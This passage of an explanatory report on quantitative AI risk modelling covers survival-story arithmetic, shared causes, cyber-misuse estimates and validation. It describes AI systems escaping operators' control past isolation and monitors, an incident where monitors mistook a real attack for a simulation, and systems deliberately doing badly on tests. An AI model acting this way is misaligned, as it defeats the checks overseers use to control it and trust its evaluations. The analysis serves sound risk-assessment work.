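The entrant admitted several other weaknesses. The model assumes that researchers solve alignment in a single step that removes all the risk, though progress might be partial. It also assumes that time is their main constraint, though money or expertise might matter more, and it leaves out how governments would respond. The survey had ambiguous questions and didn't ask respondents to assume that a catastrophe would come by 2070, and its designer had no training in survey design. Some respondents gave no date for alignment, which the entrant took to mean they thought it impossible.

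The result also doesn't transfer directly to Carlsmith's own figures. When he explained his 40 percent for premise 3, he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If his figure already allows for that progress, adding a race would count the progress twice. Still, the essay shows that the order of events can change an estimate by a third, so a reviewer has reason to ask whether a static model already accounts for timing.

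### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin at the other end. They suppose that AI systems will become extremely powerful and destroy humanity, then ask what could prevent it. They find four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
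- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

Their totals aren't comparable with Carlsmith's because they cover the next few thousand years instead of the period to 2070, and because their definition of destruction includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction.

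A forecaster gives each story a probability of success, assuming that the earlier ones have failed. The probability of destruction is the product of the four probabilities of failure. With every story at 50 percent, it is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or 6.25 percent. Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary forecasters.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
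|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story. Multiplied across four stories, this makes the pessimist's probability of destruction 6,561 times the optimist's. A hesitant pessimist who gives every story a probability between 5 and 25 percent gets a probability of destruction between about 32 and 81 percent. The paper gives the lower figure as 24 percent, which is an arithmetic error.

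Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 percent. They argue that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, there is at least a 20 percent chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive. To keep the total risk no higher than 5 percent, a forecaster has to give alignment or oversight at least a 75 percent chance of working. They regard that as a strong attitude. It is a demanding one when the period is thousands of years, but some AI researchers would accept it, so the calculation is more useful for showing optimists what they have to defend than for proving them wrong.

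A sceptic can dismiss a story of disaster as speculation, but an argument that starts from survival requires them to explain what they expect to prevent disaster and why. The arithmetic still has the same form as Carlsmith's because destruction requires a series of failures, whereas in Soares's version survival would require a series of successes.

Omitting a route to catastrophe makes Carlsmith's estimate too low, but omitting a survival story makes Cappelen and colleagues' estimate too high. The philosopher Leonard Dung raised this objection to their method, and in a reply to critics they accept that it gives an upper bound, though they doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend might stay away for a reason not on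 the list, but that is unlikely. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because people know from experience why friends miss parties, and nobody has experience of a civilisation living with extremely powerful AI.

Dung suggested a fifth story, in which many powerful AI systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues are willing to include it. Giving it a 50 percent chance would cut the moderate optimist's total from 6.25 to about 3.1 percent, below the 5 percent that Cappelen and colleagues argued for. If they instead treated it as a form of oversight and left the oversight story at 50 percent, the total would stay at 6.25 percent. The total therefore depends on whether the modeller lists a rescue separately, which is the multiple-stage problem again.

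Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows that adding four unknown survival stories, each with a 50 percent chance, would reduce the 6.25 percent to 0.39 percent. He concludes that nobody has a sensible basis for putting a number on unknown stories. Leak terms face the same difficulty.

His main criticism is that the four stories aren't separate barriers. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, and that works only if the other AI is aligned. Suppose that oversight has a 50 percent chance overall, divided equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, only the second half remains, a 25 percent chance. The total becomes

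0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.094

or 9.4 percent, half as high again. If a third of the oversight methods depend on aligned AI and another third on a successful ban, the total is 10.4 percent.

These figures depend on dividing probability equally between possibilities nobody can tell apart, a principle Grossi himself calls controversial. Cappelen and colleagues' formula already allows for the effect of earlier failures on later chances, since it includes the chance of oversight given that alignment has failed. Grossi's example shows that a forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question probably hasn't thought about what the earlier failures imply.

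The formula handles feedback less well. Grossi imagines that a serious accident leads governments to attempt a ban. Research funding disappears, but a powerful AI emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date. He sees a precedent in nuclear power, where accidents slowed the research that might have produced safer reactors. An AI that learned of the attempted ban might also decide that humans were a threat to it. The four-story model doesn't distinguish between cases where nobody attempted a ban and cases where a failed attempt made things worse. A modeller could separate the two and give alignment and oversight different probabilities in each, but would then have more numbers to estimate.

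In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) doubts that a technical plateau would end the danger. She draws on Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative catastrophe, which doesn't require superintelligence, and compares it to a financial crisis. Banks can run down their reserves for years without any one of them causing a crash, until a shock brings down many at once. She also argues that accidents might not lead to a ban, because a weakening system can absorb shocks until it reaches a tipping point.

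In reply, Cappelen and colleagues say that AI systems able to cause human extinction over hundreds of years would count as extremely powerful, so no technical plateau would have happened. That keeps the definition consistent but makes the first story harder to achieve, because barriers to superintelligence are no longer enough. A moderate optimist who therefore lowered the probability of that story from 50 to 30 percent would get a total risk of 8.75 percent. They also concede that their definition leaves out a future in which people survive with permanently low welfare, another of Vredenburgh's concerns.

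### Steps with a shared cause

The problem Grossi found with oversight can be much larger in a longer chain. If five steps each have a 50 percent chance and are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.5⁵, about 3 percent.

Now suppose that a shared cause makes every step 90 percent likely in half of all cases and 10 percent likely in the other half. Each step still has a 50 percent chance on average, but the chance of all five is

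0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295

or about 30 percent, nearly ten times as high. An expert who checked each step separately would find nothing wrong with the first model.

Carlsmith's way of asking the question can account for a shared cause. In the example, once the first step has happened, the forecaster should suspect that the shared cause is present. The second step then has a probability of 82 percent, the third 89 percent, and the last two about 90 percent each. Multiplying 50 percent by these figures gives the correct 30 percent. The method fails only if the forecaster doesn't raise the later probabilities enough, which was one of the biases Carlsmith worried about. In his own chain, the difficulty of alignment is an obvious shared cause. If alignment turns out to be very hard, premises 3, 4 and 5 all become more likely.

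When any one event is enough to cause a catastrophe, shared causes lower the overall probability instead. In the example, the chance that at least one of the five events happens is 97 percent if they are independent and 70 percent if they have the shared cause. A disjunctive model such as Soares's can therefore overstate the danger if its author treats related routes as independent.

Modelling every dependence between parameters takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that a model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, usually without a good reason. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But each dependence needs its own estimate, and those estimates can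 be so uncertain that including them makes the model worse.

Modelling a single shared cause takes much less work. The example needed only the probability that the cause is present and the chance that a step happens with and without it. A modeller can start with whichever cause would affect the most steps, such as the skill of the AI system or the care its developer takes, and add another only if the first changes the result.

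### Rearranging the release model

The safety board can test the structure of its own model in the same way. It restates the model in reverse, adds time, adds a shared cause, and checks after each change whether its decision would be different.

Take the third route in the release example, in which the system escapes its operators' control and does damage, at 0.5 percent a year. Suppose the modellers got this figure by multiplying four invented probabilities. The system tries to get out during the year (0.2), its isolation from the internet fails (0.25), the monitors miss the attempt (0.25), and the staff fail to stop it (0.4):

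0.2 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.005

To restate the route in reverse, the modellers list what would prevent the damage. The system might not try to escape, or the isolation might hold. Otherwise the monitors have to notice the attempt and the staff have to stop it. Both are necessary, because staff can't stop an attempt they don't know about, and noticing it is useless if they respond too late. The original chain treated them as two separate defences, either of which would be enough. With the same four numbers, the chance that both work is 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.45, so the probability of this route is

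0.2 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.0275

That is 2.75 percent instead of 0.5. The total for all three routes rises from about 3 percent to 5.2 percent, above the board's 5 percent limit.

Next the modellers account for changes during the year. Suppose engineers will install better isolation after six months, halving the risk of this route from then on. Its probability for the year falls to about 2.1 percent and the total falls to 4.5 percent, which is under the limit again. The board would now be relying on the engineers to finish on schedule, which nobody could have seen from the original model.

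The last change is to allow for a shared cause of failure. The monitors miss a quarter of attempts on average, but they may miss more when the isolation has failed, because the same fault can affect both. A badly configured test could leave a connection open and also cause the monitors to classify a real attack as simulated. Both problems showed up in the Mythos 5 incident and the later tests on its record. If the monitors miss 60 percent of attempts when the isolation has failed, the route's probability is about 2.9 percent and the total is 5.3 percent, even with the new isolation on schedule.

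The board's decision changed each time, so it can't use the original 3 percent to justify a public release. If every route had been a tenth as likely, all the versions would have given totals below 0.6 percent, and the board could have stopped worrying about these changes.

The board now needs to know how well the monitors work after the isolation has failed. If the new isolation arrives on time and the other numbers are right, the total passes 5 percent once the monitors miss about 48 percent of the escape attempts that get past the isolation. The company can measure the miss rate by disabling the isolation in a closed test network, staging escape attempts, and counting how many the monitors catch.

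## Checking the numbers and the uncertainty

The company can stage escape attempts and count how many its monitors miss. But modellers have to use old data and expert judgment to estimate numbers that can't be counted, such as how many criminal gangs would take up a new kind of attack because of an AI system that doesn't exist yet. A reviewer needs to know how much of the result depends on the data and how much on the judgment.

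Murray and colleagues set out a method for this in 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack and shows enough working for a reader to follow one number, the number of gangs that carry out a certain ransomware attack, from raw data to result. In this attack, a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized firm through a flaw in its online software, copies its files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

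### A baseline of ten gangs

The baseline starts with the developers who rent out ransomware and the affiliates who use it. The modellers assumed that three large developers have 150 affiliates each and five others have 50 each, which makes 700. They judged that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs. Of those, 40 percent would attack firms of this size, 40 percent of the remainder would both steal and encrypt files, and 29 percent of the rest would get in through a software flaw:

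200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9.3

They rounded this to 10 and gave a range of 1 to 40, with a 5 percent chance that the true number is below 1 and a 5 percent chance that it is above 40.

They calculated the range by varying the shares while keeping the 700 fixed. That figure covers only eight developers, although the same analysis put the total at about 80. The second 40 percent is also uncertain. Other sources they cite found data theft in 83 to 96 percent of ransomware cases, though some of the gangs involved may not have encrypted anything.

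The modellers put the number of attempts at 200 a year for each gang. Part of the evidence was that affiliates of large ransomware operations seemed to have three or four victims a year each. The modellers treated this as a figure for one person, multiplied it by ten for the gang, and divided by a 10 percent chance of success to get 350 attempts. But elsewhere they use "affiliate" to mean the whole gang. If the affiliates in the data were gangs, the same arithmetic gives about 35 attempts, well below the stated range's lower bound of 75. The error may be small, because some of the data did concern individuals and the final 200 relied more on an estimate of staff time, but readers could not detect it from the range alone.

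With a 6.4 percent chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the baseline is

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The modellers checked this against the $813 million in ransoms that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the members of these gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, which is fairly close. But the check scales up income per person, so the estimate of ten gangs cancels out, and the result would be the same with one gang or forty.

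### Asking experts what AI would change

The modellers next linked the number of gangs to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI systems. They used BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how many gangs would carry out this attack if a given task were the hardest one an AI system could reliably solve.

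The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. They worked only on the ransomware attack, which had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert gave 50 sets of answers. Each set included a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between the lowest and highest values.

The experts then met online to discuss their disagreements, with help from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. On the number of gangs, some argued that the main barrier for newcomers is gaining a ransomware developer's trust, rather than anything technical. LockBit, one of the largest, had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could use old, freely available ransomware code. Afterwards everyone gave a second, final estimate, and nobody had to agree with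 the group.

AI systems don't master tasks in order of difficulty, although the question depends on that assumption. The modellers ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, and the best system in their data had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the modellers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had failed at 12 of those and solved three much harder ones.

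### From answers to a distribution

The modellers fit a curve to each expert's answers. For a quantity with no natural upper limit, such as the number of gangs, they use a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its average is (a + 4m + b)/6. If the baseline's 1 and 40 were the outer limits and 10 the most likely value, the average would be 13.5 gangs. That is higher than the most likely value because the range extends further above 10 than below it.

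A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. Drawing all the values in a run from one expert preserves the differences between optimists and pessimists. An expert who thinks one step is easy may think they all are, which affects the total as a shared cause would. Averaging the experts before multiplying would lose that effect.

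Nine experts had taken weeks over one attack, so the modellers also had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five different cybersecurity specialists. It did this for all nine attacks. For the ransomware attack, its answers led to these results:

| Quantity | AI assistance | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | None (baseline) | 1 | 10 | 40 |
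| Gangs | Best systems of October 2025 | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Gangs | A system that solves the hardest tasks | 5 | 18 | 64 |
| Damage a year | Best systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Damage a year | A system that solves the hardest tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the damage range is roughly 100 to 200 times the bottom. The human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than this, in places by over ten times as much.

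### Nine attacks and two ageing benchmarks

The nine attacks range from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. In seven of them, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage, most of all in phishing. Depending on the attack, AI mainly added attackers, raised their chance of success or made each success more harmful.

In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts sometimes said this was because current AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But Murray and colleagues found that the estimates also fell because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. If the baseline is 1, 10 and 40 gangs and a simulated expert answers 8, 10 and 12, the best guess stays at 10 but the average drops from 13.5 to 10, so AI seems to have cut the number of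 gangs by a quarter. This is a good reason to follow the modellers' advice against using their exact figures for decisions.

The benchmarks are also becoming outdated. The modellers used Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, for some factors. GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of it in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of the tasks it attempted in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them with 30 attempts at each. Cybench can no longer distinguish between the strongest systems, so any part of a risk model that depends on it will produce the same result for every later system, however capable. The BountyBench score was already out of date in 2025, because the public leaderboard had no results for newer systems.

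A board using these models today would therefore need the rows for a system that solves the hardest tasks. Those rows are the least certain, because no AI system had such abilities when the experts and Claude made the estimates. The human experts disagreed more about the number of gangs and other quantities as the tasks got harder.

### What the range leaves out

The ranges describe uncertainty about average yearly damage. A 95th percentile of $1.7 billion means the modellers see a 5 percent chance that the average is higher. It doesn't mean that damage will exceed that amount in one year out of 20.

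This matters most for extreme outcomes. The baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year. Suppose, with invented figures, that one success in 1,000 spreads out of control and costs $5 billion. An expert thinking of ordinary attacks would still estimate the damage at $0.8 million per attack. The true average would be $5.8 million, and the expected yearly damage would be about $740 million instead of $102 million. The chance of at least one $5 billion attack in a given year would be 12 percent. The safety board's limit applies to the chance of a single catastrophe, so the board needs the 12 percent figure, which can't be calculated from the average damage alone.

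Other omissions push the estimate in different directions. The cyber models assume that attackers can get round an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't respond with new defences. Both assumptions make the risk look higher. But tests may understate what an AI system can do, because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system deliberately did badly. Murray and colleagues expect that if they added this possibility to their models, it would matter more than any other parameter, because understated test results would lower every estimate based on them at once.

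### Checking the experts

To test their review process, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert a baseline model with 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. They raised the chance that attackers can run their software from 50 to 85 percent and the chance that the attackers gain administrator rights from 70 to 90 percent, and they cut the chance that the attackers can collect the files from 90 to 25 percent. The expert objected to all three changes.

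Someone who picked three of the 12 values at random would have a 1 in 220 chance of picking the three false ones. But the modellers don't report whether the expert also objected to the other nine. If he objected to most of them, his objections to the false ones prove little. He also knew that some values might be false, which few reviewers have reason to suspect.

Two of the objections were mild. He called the first falsified estimate "probably a little high" and suggested 60 percent, and said much the same of the second without giving a number. Together, the two falsifications would have more than doubled the estimated chance of a successful attack. A reviewer may let an estimate pass if it seems a little high, but multiplying several such estimates can produce a large error.

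The test shows that one expert who is watching for errors can notice large ones in familiar steps, but not that the original numbers were right, because the expert and the modellers may share the same mistaken beliefs. It also covered only the baseline, which can be compared with past cases. A more convincing version would use several reviewers, give some of them a model with no false values, and report every objection.

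If the nine experts who estimated the effects of AI judged their own uncertainty well, they should have given wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38, so some adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly did. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. These comparisons don't show who was right, and the group's average could also be wrong.

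### AI systems as estimators

A panel of AI systems costs much less than a panel of experts and can answer thousands of questions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) goes further and uses AI systems as both the experts and the mediator, so people only specify the problem. Each simulated expert gives an estimate with reasons, receives feedback, and revises the estimate in later rounds. Murray and colleagues used a single round because a second did not noticeably improve the estimates.

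Claude's probabilities for the ransomware attack were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 percent lower than the experts'. In an earlier comparison, its estimates closely matched those of one group of human experts but matched those of a second group less well.

Claude's caution may partly reflect its instructions. The published prompts tell it that it has been overconfident and that AI errors make an attack more likely to fail. Both may be true, but a modeller who includes them in the prompt can't treat Claude's low estimates as independent evidence that AI helps attackers only a little.

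The five simulated specialists also disagreed less than the human experts did. They were one AI system given five job descriptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. They sometimes expected less help from a system that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could also solve all the easier ones. The researchers suggest that Claude's judgments of difficulty may have been more accurate than their ranking, which is possible, since AI had also produced most of that ranking.

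The process therefore used AI at several points, to rank the BountyBench tasks, write the specialists' profiles and estimate how much AI would help criminals. If AI systems tend to underestimate what similar systems can do, that error could enter at each point, and comparing AI estimates with each other wouldn't expose it. Using systems from several developers would help a little, but it would help more to test them on questions with known answers, such as how often attackers succeeded in cases the systems had never seen.

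The circularity is more serious for the board's third route, in which the AI system itself escapes control. A company that asked the system to estimate the probability of its own escape would be relying on the system's honesty to find out whether the system was safe.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the risk of human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three possible sources for a probability. The first is a count of past cases, which insurers use for accidents, but there are no past cases of human extinction by AI. The second is a theory, such as the physics astronomers use to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third is personal judgment, and they argue that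 governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of judgments that nobody can check.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill with very rare events. They point to a forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The two groups had months to persuade each other, but their estimates still differed by about a factor of eight.

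The usual reply is that people who avoid numbers still act on beliefs about how likely things are. Scott Alexander had made this argument earlier the same year in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, where he argued that probabilities express such beliefs more clearly than words. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Experts can't do that with a claim that AI "significantly" raises a risk.

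That is a good defence of writing numbers down, but it doesn't make them accurate enough to justify a law. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and called for policies that make society more resilient whichever forecast is right. Their objection is strongest against a single probability of extinction and weaker against the ransomware baseline, because there are records of gangs, victims and payments. The board's question falls between the two, since cyberattacks have caused over $1 billion in damage but no AI system has escaped control and caused a catastrophe.

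If the board waits for better evidence, it is in effect choosing to withhold the system. But it can take the critics' advice to prefer a decision that would be right across a wide range of estimates. To do that, it needs to know which estimates would change its decision.

### Sensitivity analysis

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed. The table shows this for the release model in its original form, using invented ranges for the inputs. The original total is about 3 percent, and the limit is 5 percent.

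| Route | Estimate for the year | Plausible range | Total across that range | Value that brings the total to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on infrastructure | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4% | 2.0% to 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Biological weapon | 1% | 0.2% to 3% | 2.2% to 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Escape from control | 0.5% | 0.1% to 2% | 2.6% to 4.4% | 2.6% |

Only the infrastructure estimate can push the total over the limit by itself, so the board might decide to investigate that one first. But the other two together can also push it over, to 6.4 percent, if both are at the top of their ranges. The board would not find this by changing one input at a time.

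Random sampling varies all the inputs at once. The modeller can then hold one factor fixed and see how much the spread of results changes. Murray and colleagues did this for the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. All four contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no study of a single factor would have made the result much more precise.

The results depend on the ranges, which usually come from the people who made the estimates. If the modellers had given the infrastructure attack a range of 1 to 2 percent, it would have looked harmless. The last column of the table doesn't depend on the ranges, so it is more useful. A critic who thinks the risk of an infrastructure attack is 4 percent can see at once that the disagreement matters.

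### The chance that the model is wrong

Changing the inputs can't reveal an error in the structure. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to allow for such errors. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The overall risk is the sum of two parts. The first is the model's estimate multiplied by the probability that its argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is unsound, multiplied by the probability that it is unsound.

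They had in mind arguments that a particle collider had almost no chance of destroying the Earth. Suppose an argument puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is one in a million if it is. The total risk is then about two in a billion, and half of it comes from the possible flaw. If the risk given a flaw were one in 1,000, the total would be about one in a million, and the original estimate would hardly matter.

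Experts do make such errors. Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Varying the inputs to their calculation would not have revealed the error, because the calculation left out that lithium's reaction.

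Suppose the safety board has 80 percent trust in its 3 percent estimate and thinks the risk would be 15 percent if the model is wrong. The result is

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 15% = 5.4%

That is above the 5 percent limit, so the board shouldn't release the system to the public. If the risk is 15 percent when the model is wrong, the board would need to be more than about 83 percent confident that the model is right for the overall risk to fall below the limit.

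The formula doesn't supply the 80 percent or the 15 percent, so a developer could choose values that give the answer it wants. The board can at least tie them to evidence. For example, reasonable changes to this model's structure have already moved its total from 3 percent to over 5 percent, which is a reason to trust it less. The board should also check for double counting. If the modellers have already added a leak term for missing routes, the board shouldn't lower its trust again because a route might be missing.

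A wrong model can also be too pessimistic. If the modellers forgot a defence, the true risk could be 1 percent. If the board thinks a wrong model is equally likely to mean a risk of 1 percent or 15 percent, the average is 8 percent and the total falls to 4 percent. If the board uses only the worst case, it should label that choice as a deliberate safety margin.

The lower the risk limit, the more the decision depends on how much the board trusts its model. If the limit is 0.1 percent and the risk is 15 percent when the model is wrong, the board would need to be more than 99.3 percent confident that its model is right, even if the model's risk estimate were zero. No model of catastrophic AI risk has a track record that could justify that much confidence.

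## Validating a model before any catastrophe has happened

Forecasters build a track record by comparing predictions with outcomes. An insurer, for example, can check a model of flood damage against decades of flood records. The safety board can't do this, because it wants to prevent the outcome that would test its model. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but that waiting for the outcomes would defeat the model's purpose.

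The board can still validate its model in a weaker sense, by gathering evidence on whether the model is adequate for its purpose. Several kinds of partial test provide such evidence, though some provide much less than they seem to.

### What a good fit shows

Even a long record of outcomes wouldn't prove a model true. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) explains why with an example. A scientist says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and revise her paper. A visitor who finds her at home the next day can't conclude that it is raining, because she may have decided to stay home and work despite fine weather. Modellers make the same mistake when they conclude that a model is true because its predictions match the data.

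Failed predictions are also hard to interpret. A wrong prediction shows that some part of a model is wrong, but not whether that part is the main idea or one of the many assumptions needed to apply it.

Several models can also fit the same data. Suppose one model of ransomware has 10 gangs making 200 attempts a year each, and another has 100 gangs making 20 each. Both fit a record of 2,000 attempts a year. If AI brings in ten new gangs that behave like the existing ones, the first model predicts 4,000 attempts a year and the second 2,200. You can't tell from the past total which model is right, and the choice between them affects the forecast only once AI changes the number of gangs or how they behave.

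Oreskes and colleagues were especially wary of models that their builders had tuned to fit past data. Such models usually need more tuning when new data arrive, so their good fit is partly forced. The researchers concluded that observations can only partly confirm a model, though more numerous and varied observations confirm it more strongly. They preferred to describe a model's performance as good or poor rather than call the model "validated", because that word discourages further scrutiny.

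### Testing adequacy instead of truth

Parker instead recommends testing whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose. She sees little point in testing whether the whole model is true, because modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false.

Evaluators can sometimes validate a model directly by trying it in a sample of the uses it is meant for. For example, engineers can compare a wind farm's predicted output with its real output on many days. Testing a model of a radioactive leak from a reactor this way would require real leaks, so scientists could instead check how well it predicts the spread of other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model would work for the reactor.

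Evaluators can also inspect how a model is built or test its components separately. But a large error in one component may do no harm if another offsets it. Evaluators then have to combine all this evidence into a verdict, and Parker observes that they often don't explain how.

Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues also suggested internal checks, such as testing whether the same inputs rank as most important when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking shows that the model is coherent. But a coherent model can still be wrong about the world, so the board needs evidence from outside the model as well.

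### How little quiet years prove

The easiest evidence to collect is that no catastrophe has happened so far. Suppose one team puts the risk at 1 percent a year, another puts it at 10 percent, and three years pass without a catastrophe. The probability of that is 0.99³, or about 0.970, if the first team is right, and 0.9³, or 0.729, if the second is.

0.970 ÷ 0.729 ≈ 1.33

Three quiet years therefore favour the first team's lower figure by only about 1.33 to 1. A board member who first thought the two teams equally likely to be right should now give the first team a 57 percent chance. Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by 1.1, so they take 32 years in total to pass 20 to 1. A single catastrophe would favour the second team by 10 to 1, which would cancel the evidence from about 24 quiet years.

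The board has to make a finer distinction, between a risk just below its 5 percent limit and one just above it. Three years without a catastrophe favour a 3 percent annual risk over a 6 percent annual risk by 1.1 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 95 such years. Even that estimate assumes the risk stays constant, but a year without a catastrophe when AI systems are weak is little evidence of the risk when they are strong.

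Human extinction raises a further problem, because nobody would be left to observe it. Anyone who looks back will find a record without an extinction, whether the yearly risk was 1 percent or 10 percent. Some people conclude that the record provides no evidence about the risk. Others reply that survival is still evidence of a lower risk, just as a prisoner who survives a firing squad has reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The dispute makes little practical difference here, because even on the second view, three years without an extinction favor a yearly risk of 1 percent over 10 percent by only 1.33 to 1. It doesn't affect the board's own limit much either, because an event that kills 50 people would leave many others to observe it.

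### Trials of whether AI helps novices

A controlled trial can test one important component of a risk model, how much AI helps an attacker. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results.

The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience who spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble parts of making a virus. Of these, 77 could use the leading large language models (LLMs) of the time, without the usual safety filters, and 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

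Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). AI users did tend to get further before they stopped, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

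The trial's designers had assumed success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a risk model in which mid-2025 AI made novices five times as successful, but it provides little evidence about one in which AI made them 1.5 times as successful.

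AI gave novices far more help with problems they could solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted. The AI systems were from much the same period as those in the laboratory study, but a modeller who took the uplift from this study would get a much higher estimate of risk than one who took it from the laboratory study.

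That AI can supply knowledge but not practical skill is probably only part of the explanation. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* what researchers at SecureBio and RAND found when they reread the laboratory trial's chat records and notebooks. In one task, the original records suggested that 56 AI users had chosen the right materials but only 12 of them had finished, so practical skill looked like the obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41 percent, rather than 21 percent. AI had often given bad advice at the planning stage, and the systems of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

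The laboratory result is therefore a poor guide to newer systems. METR (2026) points out that four new leading AI models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas companies often release a system within days or weeks of finishing it. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies run on every system. This works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the system. The trial also tested only novices, so it provides little evidence about what AI would add to a team of experts.

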